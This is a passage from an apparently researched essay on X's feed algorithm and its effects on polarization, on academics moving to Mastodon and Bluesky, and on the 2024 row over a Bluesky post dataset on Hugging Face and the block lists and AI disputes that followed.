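Both feeds drew on the same user's account, so differences in taste between users can't explain the gap. The last row is also evidence against the possibility that the ranked feed was giving people the angry tweets they would have picked for themselves, at least for politics, since users said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed.

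The team also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted, and it contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also showed fewer tweets from opponents. Ranking tweets by what people say they want would therefore make the feed more pleasant and perhaps more one-sided. But civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce in the pool, which held only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the old ranking.

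The study measured each reader's reaction immediately after a tweet, so it doesn't show whether the reactions last. Its volunteers were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw in their "For You" feeds and measured the effect. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked it for eight kinds of content, including partisan hostility, support for political violence and opposition to cooperating with the other party. A political post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. About a tenth of the average feed was hostile by this definition.

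The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one treatment group, which cut exposure to those posts by 91%. It added hostile posts to the feeds of another, which raised exposure by 23%. Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged throughout.

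Afterwards, people rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. According to the paper, American attitudes took about three years to shift that far, but the change is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

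Anger moved by about five points out of a hundred in each direction while people were using the site, but the survey at the end found no clear difference in emotions between the groups. A complaint in the 2024 LessWrong thread was that X slowly changes how its users think. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the mix of posts affects how people feel about opponents and makes them angrier for a while. It didn't measure reasoning, and a week is too short to test a claim about habits that form over years.

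Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted, or in how long they stayed on X. If that holds up, X could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. But the experiment might have missed a small loss, which could matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people use the ranked feed for weeks, which neither of those studies did. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the "For You" feed or the newest-first "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

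The results depended on where people started. About 1,200 participants had been using the newest-first feed. Among them, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up with somewhat more conservative views than those who didn't:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable.
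- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

An index combining all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The much larger group who had started on the ranked feed showed no comparable change when they switched it off.

The likely reason is that the ranked feed had changed whom people followed. Among participants who let the team see their accounts, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Going back to the newest-first feed doesn't undo this, because that feed shows posts from accounts a person already follows. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only 556 people.

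Switching feeds had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect, but their experiment changed the amount of hostile material and left most of the feed alone. Switching replaced the whole feed, bringing in jokes, news and posts from strangers along with the hostile material, and some of their effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi's team also excluded people who saw almost no politics.

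### Replies to people one disagrees with

A study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* links these results to the weight given to replies. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about their values, such as tolerance and tradition, and compared the answers with posts in both of their feeds in September and October 2024. The ranked feed was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

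Replies seem to be why X's feed shows users posts that clash with their values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions, but that people often replied to posts they disliked, and the system appeared to learn a lot from those replies. The study was observational, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, a user with unusual values will see many clashing posts wherever the software draws posts from. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, possibly because of what they reply to or just because of how many right-wing posts there are on X.

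Bier, who had left X by then, replied that the finding was out of date. Bier agreed that angry replies had been the largest cause of such posts, and said a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut them by an order of magnitude. The code shows a smaller change, adding 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it. The claimed reduction may still be right, since a modest change in scores can completely reorder a feed, but Bier gave no data to support it.

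### Musk's changes and older ones

Some of these changes clearly resulted from Musk's purchase, including paid priority, the end of free data, the rules on links, logging in and blocking, and the use of a Grok-based model. But Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016 and ordered it by predicted reactions long before Musk bought the company. LeCun and Gebru's quarrel over PULSE spread through that system in 2020.

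None of the four feed studies has measurements from before October 2022, so none can separate the effects of ranking from those of Musk's ownership. Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with an unranked one under the same owner, so their figures describe ranking. The conservative shift in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment looks more like Musk's influence, but they cite an earlier study in which the ranked feed already favoured right-wing content under the previous management. Their experiment also took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

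The Leibniz Institute for Media Research suggested in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that nobody at X needs to program a political slant, because a model trained on people's reactions learns that anger holds their attention. That would explain why a slant existed before the purchase, though the owner may still have made it stronger.

Researchers could easily have tested this directly by running Milli's comparison on the same people in September 2022 and again a year later, but nobody can collect the missing half of that data now. If the gap in anger between the two feeds had grown, the new management would have been a plausible cause, though the departure of some users in between and the arrival of ChatGPT would have complicated any study of posts about AI.

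### From party politics to arguments about AI

The participants in these studies were ordinary American users, and most of the outcomes were about Democrats and Republicans. The effect sizes don't carry over to AI safety and e/acc, because AI safety researchers are unusual users of X and people often grow up with the two parties, unlike these two camps. People might hold newer and less settled opinions about accelerationists than about Republicans, and those opinions would be easier to shift. Or they might know several accelerationists personally and care little about what the feed shows them.

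The mechanism should carry over better, because the published weights have no separate rule for AI. A reply to a post about instrumental convergence counts the same as a reply to one about immigration. The effect on users probably depends on how political an argument seems to them. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked feed's selection to the newest-first one, but they disliked it for political tweets. They might react to a thread on a new training method as they did to tweets overall, and to a thread on whether AI safety people want to ban open-source models as they did to political tweets.

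The finding about follows may be the most useful one for understanding the AI debate. Many people started reading about AI on Twitter in the months after ChatGPT came out, when the ranked feed was the default. If they followed the accounts it showed them and kept following them, the ranking of early 2023 may still affect whose arguments they read. Nobody has checked this for AI accounts. Doing so would require follow lists from before and after that period, which became expensive to collect when Twitter ended free data access.

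Researchers could repeat Piccardi's experiment with X users who discuss AI by having a language model label contempt for "doomers" or "accelerationists" instead of partisan hostility. They could also record whether participants reply to people from other groups, since a calmer feed would be a mixed success if it worked by hiding those people. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough participants. Piccardi's team had 727, enough to measure an effect to within about two degrees. For a specialist community, 200 would be a realistic number, but the margin would then be nearly four degrees, and an effect as small as the one the team found would probably go undetected.

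## Studies of academics leaving Twitter/X

Other researchers have tracked academics who posted less on X after Musk's purchase or opened accounts elsewhere, whereas the feed experiments followed people who stayed. Academics are easier to trace than most users because many use the same name on their papers and their accounts. But few of the academics in these studies work on AI, and only one study gives separate results for computer science.

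### Posting less, autumn 2022

In *The Vibes Are Off*, Bisbee and Munger (2024) followed more than 15,700 Twitter accounts belonging to academics in economics, political science, sociology and psychology. The number of accounts active each day had been falling since 2021, then dropped sharply in early November 2022, just after Musk took over. The total number of tweets fell even more steeply later that month.

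Academics always tweet less around Christmas, so Bisbee and Munger also compared each account's weekly tweets with the same week a year earlier, and still found a decline. They then used a statistical method to estimate when behaviour changed, without entering the date of Musk's purchase. It picked 18 November in 71.5% of repeated samples. Musk announced the next day that he was restoring Donald Trump's account, and Bisbee and Munger suggest that this was the last straw for many social scientists. That is plausible, but they looked for an explanation after finding the date, and Musk had also made mass layoffs and other changes that autumn.

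ChatGPT can't explain the drop among these social scientists, because OpenAI didn't release it until 30 November.

Accounts that Twitter had verified before it began selling the badge cut back on new tweets and quote tweets more than other accounts did, so prominent academics were starting fewer conversations. Replies and reposts fell about equally in both groups. The study covers only Twitter, so it can't show whether academics posted on Mastodon instead or just wrote less.

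### Mastodon, 2022 to 2023

Mastodon was the first popular alternative to Twitter. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) tracked 7,542 academics' Mastodon accounts from November 2022 to October 2023. The number who were posting fell from 7,505 to 2,398, less than a third of the total. The study also matched 3,131 of these academics to Twitter accounts and found that about 80% were still active there, so most had joined Mastodon without leaving Twitter.

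One reason is that their audience hadn't moved. An academic with 3,000 Twitter followers started on Mastodon with almost none, and could still use Twitter to reach most of the other people who had moved.

Mastodon's design made it harder to build a new audience. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers. Users can follow people on other servers, but newcomers have to choose a server before knowing who uses which one. The academics in the study were spread over 342 servers, an average of 22 per server.

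Enthusiasm for Mastodon also faded after the first surge. In November 2022 many academics were talking about leaving Twitter, so newcomers to Mastodon had plenty of people to talk to and an obvious topic. As people left, those who remained got fewer replies and had less reason to stay. Threads and Bluesky then gave people still looking for a replacement other places to try.

Wang and colleagues emphasise the scattered servers and the competition, but it's hard to say how much each mattered. Bluesky's later success fits the idea that servers were a large part of the problem, since most newcomers there don't need to think about them. But Bluesky also benefited from two more years of dissatisfaction with X and a surge around the 2024 election.

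### The coordination problem

Academics might all prefer a new site and still stay on Twitter/X, because each gains by moving only if enough of their contacts move too. This coordination problem follows from the network effect.

Suppose Maya, the imaginary machine learning researcher from earlier, has 100 contacts on X. Talking to a contact is worth 1 point to her on X and 1.5 points on Bluesky, which she finds more pleasant. At first, assume everyone must choose one site. If 30 of her contacts have moved, Bluesky is worth 45 points to her and X is worth 70, so she stays. She moves only once more than 40 have gone. If she and all 100 contacts moved, she would have 150 points instead of 100, but she would lose almost everything by going first.

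In reality, people can use both sites. Suppose running two accounts takes Maya 10 points of effort, contacts who join Bluesky also keep their X accounts, and she talks to each person on the better site available.

| Contacts who have joined Bluesky | Maya uses only X | Maya uses both | Maya uses only Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 95 | 15 |
| 30 | 100 | 105 | 45 |
| 70 | 100 | 125 | 105 |
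| 94 | 100 | 137 | 141 |

Maya opens a Bluesky account once more than 20 contacts have joined, but she gives up X only when more than 90 have. Second accounts make it easier to join a new site but harder to leave the old one, because everyone who adds an account can still be found on X.

This affects people who argue about AI. If 15 of Maya's contacts work at AI companies and post only on X, she'll keep both accounts no matter how many of the others join Bluesky. An ecologist whose colleagues all move doesn't have that reason to stay on X. The example treats all contacts as equally valuable, but some matter more than others, and one likely employer on X might be enough to keep Maya there.

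### Bluesky, 2023 to 2024

Bluesky grew from 3 million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to more than 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (Adleyba and Varol, 2026). By late May 2025 it had about 36.2 million registered users, compared with 9.7 million on Mastodon. Registrations are a poor guide to activity because they include people who signed up and never came back.

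Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of academics on Bluesky, *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky*. They used software to look for about 276,000 academics from Twitter among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts, comparing names, handles and profile descriptions. By late 2024, 18% had opened a Bluesky account. The matching seems to have worked well, since a search by hand for 1,500 randomly chosen academics found 267, or 17.8%. Many of the Twitter accounts had been quiet for years, and among academics who had used Twitter since the start of 2024, 27% had joined Bluesky.

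Most of these people hadn't left Twitter, despite the paper's title. The percentages below come from its counts of deleted and inactive accounts in early 2025.

| Twitter account by early 2025 | Joined Bluesky (49,731 people) | No Bluesky account found (226,590 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| Kept but inactive | 14.5% | 27.8% |
| Kept and active | 66.9% | 60.7% |

Two thirds of the academics who joined Bluesky were still active on Twitter, a slightly larger share than among those who didn't join. This may be because people who like posting tend to use several sites. Some who stayed active on Twitter may still have moved most of their posting to Bluesky.

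The table also includes about 35,000 people who deleted their Twitter accounts. The software found no Bluesky account for nearly three quarters of them. Some may have gone to Mastodon or LinkedIn, used a different name, or joined Bluesky later. Others probably gave up this sort of posting. We therefore can't assume that academics who leave X continue the conversation on Bluesky.

#### When they joined

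Quelle and colleagues identified five short bursts of sign-ups.

| Dates | Event | Academics who joined Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 July 2023 | Twitter requires a login and limits how many posts people can read | 473 |
| 19–20 September 2023 | X says it may charge all users a monthly fee | 1,016 |
| 6–7 February 2024 | Bluesky opens to the public | 417 |
| 31 August 2024 | Brazil suspends access to X | 153 |
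| 6–14 November 2024 | The days after the US presidential election | 6,077 |

The November burst was by far the largest, with 1,759 academics joining on the busiest day. Even so, 84% joined outside these periods. That figure is a little misleading, because the periods are so short that someone who joined two weeks after the election counts as outside them. But it still suggests that many academics moved without being prompted by a dramatic event.

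#### Whether they followed their contacts

Academics tended to join Bluesky soon after people they knew, and the people they followed mattered more than the people who followed them. While Bluesky was invitation-only, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a person's followed accounts that joined on a given day raised that person's chance of joining that day by 3.9%. The same rise among their followers raised it by only 0.4%.

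Part of this gap may reflect who had invitations to give away. After Bluesky opened to everyone, the paper's estimates imply effects of about 1.6% for the people an academic followed and 0.3% for the academic's own followers, so the ratio between them fell from about ten to about five. Academics were apparently more worried about missing what others wrote than about losing their own readers.

Contacts might also join at similar times because they are alike. To check this, the team compared an academic's contacts with unconnected people who were equally similar in the recorded data, and found that the connection still made a difference. This is good evidence of influence, but a database can't include everything that contacts share. For example, two colleagues in one department may have joined after the same lunchtime conversation, without either having seen the other's new account.

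The study also sorted moves by how they seemed to spread. About two thirds fitted a pattern in which each contact who joins adds separately to a person's chance of joining, while 4.5% fitted one in which the person waits until a certain share of contacts has moved. This may not contradict the coordination problem, which predicts waiting, because the study modelled joining Bluesky, which is free and doesn't require giving anything up. People may well wait before leaving X. The percentages are also rough, since the classifier was trained on simulated migrations and scored 0.70 out of 1, according to a 2026 revision of the paper.

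#### Who moved

Academic success hardly predicted which academics joined Bluesky, but activity on Twitter did. Those who joined while Bluesky required invitations had 59% more Twitter followers and had written 62% more posts than those who joined later. Academics who had posted about abortion rights, economic inequality or the way Twitter was run were also more likely to join. If bridging accounts tend to be busy and well connected, they were probably among the early arrivals, although most people who joined kept their Twitter accounts.

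The average academic on Bluesky had reconnected with between 13% and 28% of their academic contacts from Twitter, depending on the measure. Those who reconnected with more of their contacts stayed active longer, with about 15 more active days for every additional ten percentage points. Having familiar people around probably helps, but people who intend to use a site heavily are also likely to look up more old contacts.

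### How starter packs rebuild a network

A newcomer to Mastodon had to find people more or less one at a time. In June 2024, Bluesky introduced starter packs, which let a user share a list of accounts that others can follow all at once with one click. A new user who receives a pack of 59 machine learning researchers from a colleague can have a full feed on the first evening.

Adleyba and Varol cite research by Balduf and colleagues, who found that starter packs accounted for up to 43% of all new follows on Bluesky on the busiest days. Accounts in a pack also gained followers and posted more, so whoever made a popular pack had some influence over who became prominent on Bluesky.

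Adleyba and Varol studied whom packs bring together, using 2,718 packs with about 145,000 members between them. The typical pack had 59 members. They included only packs that had brought in at least five users, about 1% of those they collected, so the results describe packs that people used.

Most packs seem to reproduce existing groups. A language model scored the similarity of members' posts, averaging 0.91 for pairs from the same pack, 0.83 for pairs that shared only a broad topic, and 0.79 for random pairs. Only the order of these scores means much, because the model scores almost any two accounts as fairly similar. Members followed each other back more often than they followed back outsiders. They also wrote about the same things as the pack's creator, and in every topic they were somewhat more likely than chance to be of the same gender.

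Packs can still introduce people to each other. Users who already followed at least five members of a pack typically followed only about a fifth of it. For a pack of 59, that is roughly 12 people, so one click would add another 47. But those 47 would mostly resemble the first 12. Packs are therefore better for finding more people within a field than for meeting people in another field.

A pack can mix groups. For example, a list of 20 AI safety researchers, 20 ethics scholars and 20 machine learning engineers would put all three in a newcomer's feed at once. The study doesn't show how common such packs are, since its nearest topics are "Tech & Software Development" and "Academia & Research". It also can't show whether packs created the ties between their members. Its follow data date from April 2026, almost two years after the feature appeared, and don't distinguish people who already knew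 each other from people who met through a pack.

### Asking scientists who moved

Surveys show a larger move away from Twitter than account records do. Shiffman and Wester surveyed 813 scientists, science educators and science communicators for *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*. About 40% said they had deleted their Twitter accounts, 48% said they had kept them but used them much less or not at all, and 11% said they still actively used Twitter.

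These numbers are weak evidence about scientists in general, because only people who had used Twitter and now used Bluesky could take part. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scientists on Twitter join Bluesky, and 80 of those 200 delete their Twitter accounts. A survey of the Bluesky users would find that 40% had deleted their Twitter accounts, although they make up only 8% of the original 1,000.

The survey's respondents were probably more hostile to Twitter than most Bluesky users. Shiffman advertised the survey through his own accounts, with help from other well-known scientists, and he had already published advice to leave Twitter. In Quelle's much larger sample, fewer than 19% of those who joined Bluesky had deleted their Twitter accounts, less than half the survey's figure. Differences in timing and field may explain some of that gap, since 40% of the survey's respondents worked in ecology, biology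 or environmental science.

The survey is more useful on why people moved. When respondents could give reasons in their own words, 44% said that someone in science had invited them or that the community was moving, and 30% expressed dislike of Musk. The first finding fits the evidence that academics followed their contacts. Respondents had also rebuilt a fair part of their audience, with a median of 650 followers on Bluesky compared with a peak of 1,000 on Twitter. Their memories aren't entirely reliable, since nine said they had joined Twitter before it existed.

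Shiffman and Wester asked how useful Twitter/X and Bluesky were for following new research, meeting colleagues and reaching the public, and large majorities preferred Bluesky for all three. They didn't ask whether people encountered good objections to their views. If the people who left Twitter/X mostly agreed with each other, Bluesky could easily be better for networking but worse for argument.

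A report by the academic publisher De Gruyter (2025) is less favorable to the new sites. It describes researchers as "trapped" on X, where many keep an account for visibility but no longer post. It found more engagement and trust on Bluesky and Mastodon, but still called them niche. Both surveys found that many X accounts are more or less abandoned. They differ on whether Bluesky has replaced X, as might be expected, since one of them covered only Bluesky users.

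### Mentions of papers

*Are there stars in Bluesky?* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2024) compared how often people on X and Bluesky posted links to 10,174 papers published in seven journals in 2024. Three were general science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and four covered library and information science. An average of 96 accounts on X mentioned each paper, compared with six on Bluesky. Bluesky mentions of *Nature* papers doubled in November, and mentions of *Science* papers quadrupled.

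A follow-up by Arroyo-Machado and colleagues covered 14,497 papers from the same journals up to March 2025. X was still far ahead of Bluesky over the whole period, but the gap was much smaller for papers published from November 2024 onwards. Bluesky even led for two of the information science journals, with 65% and 56% of the accounts that mentioned their papers. Those journals are small, so a few dozen users could account for its lead. The figures for *Nature* are better evidence of lasting activity. Its weekly mentions on Bluesky rose from 440 in early November to 1,412 in the middle of the month, then stayed high for months.

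The gap between X and Bluesky varies considerably depending on who counted. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, found that an average of about 28 Bluesky accounts mentioned each *Nature* paper, while the researchers' own search found about seven. Both figures were well below the 133 accounts on X.

Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* reports a finding by Digital Science, the company behind Altmetric, that in March 2025 Bluesky had more posts than X for the first time about papers published that year. X still had many more posts about research overall, because people were still sharing many older papers there. Posts about new papers are probably a better sign of where academics now share their work first.

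None of these counts measures how much people argue about a paper. Suppose 40 people post a link to a paper on AI risk with the words "important new work", and nobody answers. That paper gets 40 mentions. Then one person links to a different paper and says its main experiment is flawed, the author replies, and they argue for two days in 60 posts without repeating the link. Altmetric's Bluesky count at the time included only posts with a direct link to the paper, so the second paper would get one mention. Anyone judging by the totals would think the first paper had caused 40 times as much discussion. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues acknowledge that researchers already disagreed about what mentions mean, and that the two sites may have quite different communities.

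Mention counts can show that academics have started announcing their papers on Bluesky. Researchers would need to collect the replies and see who wrote them to find out whether academics also discuss the papers there.

### Computer scientists

Most of these studies don't show what computer scientists did. Bisbee and Munger covered four social sciences, and neither comparison of mentions included computer science journals or conferences. Shiffman and Wester's list of fields did not include computer science. In the Mastodon study, the field closest to computer science was information security, where 40.9% of the accounts kept posting.

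Quelle and colleagues found that 15.7% of academics in engineering and computer science combined joined Bluesky, compared with 26.8% in the social sciences and 31.3% in the arts and humanities. In a separate analysis that adjusted for country and other characteristics, engineers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to join than academics in the study's baseline field, while computer scientists were almost exactly as likely. This suggests that computer scientists weren't especially reluctant to join, though academics in the humanities and social sciences were more willing.

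In the same study, academics who had mentioned AI at least once were 4.7 points more likely to join Bluesky than those who hadn't. A single post containing "ChatGPT" was enough to count, so this group would include a historian complaining about students' essays as well as someone who trains language models. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that people active in AI discussions were keener than average to move. People who had posted about hobbies were also 2.2 points more likely to join, so some of the effect may come from posting about many subjects.

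The differences between fields could affect contact between AI researchers and their critics in the humanities. A philosopher and a computer scientist who used to argue on Twitter can continue on Bluesky only if both join. At the rates above, the chance of both joining would be about 5% if they decided independently, compared with 10% for two academics in the humanities. The real chances are probably higher for people who follow each other, because they influence each other's decisions. Two thirds of those who joined Bluesky were still active on Twitter, so many such pairs could have kept arguing there.

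## Machine learning researchers on Bluesky and Threads

Most academics who joined Bluesky kept their Twitter accounts, and machine learning researchers seem to have done the same. Their posts and profiles show many of them opening second accounts and some returning to X disappointed, but hardly any clearly leaving it. In November 2024, a dispute over a collection of Bluesky posts discouraged some AI developers from using the site while many other people were joining.

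### Who opened accounts

Academics who study how computers process human language were on Bluesky before that month's surge. In August, one of them wrote *Why you should join Bluesky* (Antoniak, 2024), urging other scientists to join. She wrote mainly for computer scientists who discussed their research on Twitter, and told them that Bluesky already had a strong and active community. She also said the two apps were so alike that she often struggled to remember which one she had open, so she was evidently still using both.

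Nobody seems to have published a count of machine learning posts during the surge to Bluesky, but there is one for neuroscience, a neighbouring field. The Transmitter's *‘Huge influx’ of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky* reports an average of 179 neuroscience posts a day over one week, compared with 35 a day in October and 15 in August.

The AI ethics scholar Margaret Mitchell was posting on Bluesky by late November 2024 and answering strangers who challenged her. She is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Her Bluesky posts don't show whether she had stopped using X or what the rest of her field was doing.

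Open-model developers, who release their models for others to download and change, joined Bluesky largely as a group. Hugging Face staff made a starter pack of their colleagues, most of whom were already on X and were now joining Bluesky as well, according to the announcement. One AI developer later said Hugging Face's people were the only ones who had "really moved there".

The evidence for AI company staff is weaker. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Chris Lu, a researcher at OpenAI, both have Bluesky profiles, but having a profile doesn't show that they post. Manton Reece (2025), a software developer, wrote in September that all the AI researchers were still on X and wouldn't move to more open platforms, where people would only criticise them. "All" is too strong, but a year later Fischer and Mills (2026), in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, also found company researchers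 announcing papers, job moves and resignations on X and arguing about them there. Some executives were still joining X, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and opened an account in July 2026.

Several AI safety researchers opened Bluesky accounts but did not make it their main platform. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined on 7 October 2025 and said his account would copy his posts from X. By 3 November he had published at least eight posts there, six of which pointed to longer essays on LessWrong, Redwood's blog or elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2017 wanted people to leave Facebook for blogs and Twitter, calls his Bluesky account a pure backup.

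Others put more effort into Bluesky. Chris Painter, president of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a starter pack for "AI Bluesky". Geoffrey Irving, as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, appealed for research money in a Bluesky thread. His team had reviewed more than 800 applications for alignment funding from 42 countries, liked about 100 of them, and was £13–17 million short. An appeal like this benefits from extra readers, but copied posts are less useful for argument unless the author also answers replies.

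### One million posts

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, announced on Bluesky that he had put a million public Bluesky posts on the company's website. He had collected them from the "firehose", an open stream of all activity on the site. 404 Media reported the same evening that the data included who had written each post and when. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* quotes the project's description, which suggested uses such as studying how conversations develop and how to moderate them, and ruled out building bots, faking posts and extracting personal information.

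Hundreds of people replied angrily, saying that van Strien should have asked first, and that they owned their posts and didn't want anyone training AI on them. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* also describes streams of profanity, calls for legal action and death threats.

Van Strien took the data down within about 12 hours. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates his apology to 27 November. He wrote that he had wanted to support people building tools for Bluesky but had violated principles of transparency and consent.

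The withdrawal made things worse for people worried about their posts being collected. The story spread to X, and people there and elsewhere competed to publish bigger collections. According to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, one had two million posts, another eight million and a third 298 million. The largest came with an imaginary conversation mocking someone whose posts were in it. Bluesky suspended the developer behind the two-million-post collection, then reinstated them.

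AI developers meanwhile told each other that they felt unwelcome. One had expected Bluesky to become the new home of "data Twitter" but was now pausing their participation. Another had liked the site before the row because it had little clutter and good posts from researchers. Yan decided to stay on both sites because the AI community used both.

#### The argument over consent

The developers argued that van Strien had used public data in an ordinary way. Bluesky designed the firehose for anyone to read, and outsiders use it to build apps for the site. Yan therefore rejected the words "scraped" and "stolen". The developers also argued that such data helps people study social media and improve moderation, and that a million short posts add almost nothing to the training of a large language model. McBride (2024), in *If it's public data*, argued that people should assume someone is already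 training AI on anything they post publicly.

Users could accept all of that and still object. Someone who posts a joke to 200 followers may not expect a stranger to put it in a machine learning dataset with the author's name attached. Deleting the original post also doesn't remove it from downloaded copies. Critics of the two-million-post dataset cited Bluesky's developer guidelines, which require a way to delete content when a user asks.

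European privacy law didn't settle the matter. Neil Brown, an internet lawyer, told 404 Media that handling Europeans' data doesn't automatically bring a person under the EU's rules. Where those rules do apply, he said, people can't use personal data freely just because it is public.

Mitchell, a colleague of van Strien's, agreed with the users on the principle. She approved of his response and called for making informed consent "a real thing". The dispute was therefore not simply between AI people and everyone else, although someone soon demanded that she also deal with the two-million-post dataset.

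#### Why the reaction was so strong

Yan read the critical comments, looked at a sample of the accounts behind them, and noticed two groups. One was artists, writers and musicians, some with "no AI" in their profiles. The other posted sexual material and may have feared losing control of copies of it. But Yan estimated that the two groups together made up only 10–20% of the critics. Most of the others had ordinary profiles, so these groups can't explain the size of the reaction.

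Yan passed on another theory from others in AI, that Bluesky's early members were unusually hostile to AI. That may be true, but newcomers also had a reason to be angry. McBride noticed that some people were moving to Bluesky because X had just adopted terms that let it train AI on users' posts. Bluesky had said that same month that it had "no intention" of doing this. People who had moved to get away from AI training would naturally have been upset to find a million posts on an AI company's website within weeks. Checking when the angriest accounts joined would help test this explanation.

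About six months before van Strien's dataset, researchers had published 235 million Bluesky posts from more than four million users, then 81% of all accounts. Yan cites this to show how small van Strien's collection was, but 404 Media points out that those researchers had anonymised the posts and explained how people could have theirs removed. Names and consent probably mattered more to people than the amount of data. The amount can't have been what angered them, or the earlier dataset would have caused a much bigger row. Publicity may also have mattered, since van Strien announced his dataset on Bluesky itself and a news site covered it within hours.

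Yan was also personally involved, since he had ended up on block lists, and he estimated who the critics were by looking through profiles by hand. Still, he reported that the two groups he described were a small minority, which weakened his own explanation.

### Block lists

Any Bluesky user can make a list of accounts, and subscribers can mute or block everyone on it at once. After the dataset row, people added many Hugging Face researchers and developers to anti-AI lists because of where they worked, regardless of their views on consent. An ethics scholar who subscribes to one of these lists to block people advertising AI pictures may also block a Hugging Face engineer who agrees with her about labour abuse, without either of them knowing.

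AI developers made lists too. Yan started a list of accounts he considered both anti-AI and abusive, and suggested that readers subscribe to it. A user on the list shared it with roughly 20,000 followers, some of whom seemed to treat being on it as an honour. Strangers then left anti-AI comments even under Yan's Thanksgiving message.

These lists grew. Ghedin (2026) reported in April that a technical adviser to Bluesky, who was also a partner at one of the firms that had invested in it, subscribed to a list of more than 300,000 supposed anti-AI profiles. That is too many for anyone to have judged each one carefully. A block prevents replies in both directions, so it makes little difference to contact between groups which side made a list.

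### Bluesky's own AI

After the dispute over the dataset, Bluesky said it was looking into ways to handle user consent. In March 2025 it proposed a way for users to state whether outsiders could reuse their posts for purposes such as training AI. Molly White thought proposals of this type were a good technical foundation but relied on data collectors to behave well. Some AI companies had already ignored similar instructions on websites. Van Strien would probably have respected such a signal, but the person who published 298 million posts to annoy people almost certainly wouldn't have.

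In March 2026 Bluesky announced Attie, an AI app meant to let users control the algorithms that choose their posts. Tangermann, in *Get Attie Here*, treats this as an abrupt change for a company that had presented itself as a refuge from AI. Bluesky had promised in 2024 not to train AI on people's posts, but it hadn't ruled out AI features. Many users were unimpressed by the distinction. When one of them told Jay Graber, who had just moved from chief executive to chief innovation officer, that they didn't want Attie, she replied that they didn't have to use it.

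Within a day, Attie's account was the second most blocked on Bluesky, after US vice-president JD Vance's. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that it had 142,695 blocks and 2,259 followers on 31 March, or 63 blocks for every follower. But the article notes that several popular block lists included Attie, so many of those users may have blocked it without choosing to.

The blockers were also a small part of the site. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) counted 2.74 million active accounts between 9 and 15 November 2026, of which 1.29 million posted. If all of them were still active, the accounts that blocked Attie in March would make up about 5% of that total, and the 300,000 profiles on the anti-AI list about 11%. Users in neither group may still dislike AI, but these numbers don't show that most Bluesky users were hostile to it, and a determined minority is enough to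 fill someone's replies.

Bluesky kept growing despite the arguments about AI. bskycheck's *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats* recorded 48.0 million registered accounts in early December 2026, although only about one in 18 had been active in that November week.

### People who went back to X

In August 2026 the technology writer Mike Masnick said on Bluesky that several people he knew had given up on the site and gone to X. They found AI agents helpful at work and were ridiculed when they mentioned it. Some disliked being on X but said the useful discussion of AI was there. Masnick's reports are second-hand and may concern programmers rather than AI researchers, but they describe actual returns to X, which profiles can't show.

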